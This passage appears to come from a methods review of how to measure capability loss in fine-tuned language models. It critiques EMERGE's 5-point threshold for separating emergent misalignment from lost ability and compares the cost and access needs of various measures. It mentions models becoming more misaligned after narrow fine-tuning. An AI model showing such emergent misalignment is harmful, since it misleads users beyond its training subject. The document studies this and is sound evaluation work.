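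Repeating a run on the same questions, even many times, can't show whether different questions would have given the same result. This matters if the 2,000 questions are a sample from a larger subject, but not if they cover everything the developer wants the model to know, such as every poison on a list.

### What a 5-point threshold can miss

EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, uses a simpler rule to check whether apparent misalignment might only be lost ability. It gives each model 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval, and averages the three changes in score. It flags the result if the average change is a drop of more than 5 points and misaligned behaviour rises.

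Averaged over the training datasets, Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9. None of the other six models lost more than 1.7. Ministral also showed the largest rise in misalignment, so the flag is a useful warning that some of that rise may reflect lost ability.

The threshold would miss a lot as a general test of capability loss. The three benchmarks didn't detect whatever made Qwen3-8B less coherent in the misalignment tests. The share of its answers that were coherent in those tests fell by 26.5 points, but its average benchmark score rose by 1 point.

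The rule also excludes benchmarks on the same subject as the training data. After training on faulty mathematics, the models lost an average of 22.6 points on GSM8K, but EMERGE excluded that score. Their scores on the other two tests changed by −0.3 and +0.7. The exclusion makes sense for measuring emergent misalignment, which by definition appears outside the training subject. A developer who wants to know what the model lost should include the score, which would bring the average fall across the three tests to 7.4 points.

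Even without an exclusion, a model could lose 14 points in mathematics and stay below the threshold if its other two scores didn't change.

Sampling noise matters too, because two of the tests have only 200 questions. Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as that of one model's score. If all three scores start near 80%, the average change has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A true loss of 6 points would then go unflagged about a quarter of the time.

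Five points is also a larger relative loss for a weaker model. On Thede and colleagues' scale, a fall from 80 to 75 is moderate and a fall from 20 to 15 is catastrophic. A developer could keep the 5-point rule as a warning, but should also apply it to each benchmark separately and examine the lost items.

### Cost and access

The times below come from Lee and colleagues, who measured an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one graphics processor.

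| Measurement | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and behavioural probes | Outputs | Writing and marking questions, and repeating runs |
| Perplexity | Probability of every token in a chosen text | One pass through the text |
| KL divergence | Token probabilities from both models | One pass through each model |
| Calibration | Token probabilities, or outputs if the model states its confidence | Marking the answers |
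| CKA | Activations | 13 seconds |
| Logit lens | Activations and the output layer | 26 seconds |
| Activation patching | Activations that the researcher can replace | 184 seconds, plus a list of facts with answers |
| Trained decoder | Activations | Correct answers, training and a comparison model |
| Relearning test | Weights, or a service that allows fine-tuning | Training the model and a control |

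A group of measures that required the model to write answers took 160 seconds, so patching wasn't much slower. For most of these tests, preparing the facts and comparison models is likely to take longer than running the measurement.

Large sets of written answers take more computation to generate and score. Thede and colleagues cut their 28 benchmarks to about 19,300 samples, but 14 of their 52 measures still need a language model as a judge. Reasoning models need even more computation because they write much longer answers. Yuan and colleagues allowed them up to 32,768 tokens per answer, 16 times the limit for other models.

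People outside a company often can't get the token probabilities of its models. While choosing a model to grade answers, Domingues and colleagues found that the original GPT-5 models didn't return probabilities and that GPT-6 Astra rejected requests for them. Models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 returned probabilities for at most five tokens at each step, compared with 20 in the previous generation. Five are too few to compute perplexity, because the text's actual next token may not be among them.

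Outsiders also rarely have the reference model, so they can measure what a commercial model does now but not what fine-tuning changed.
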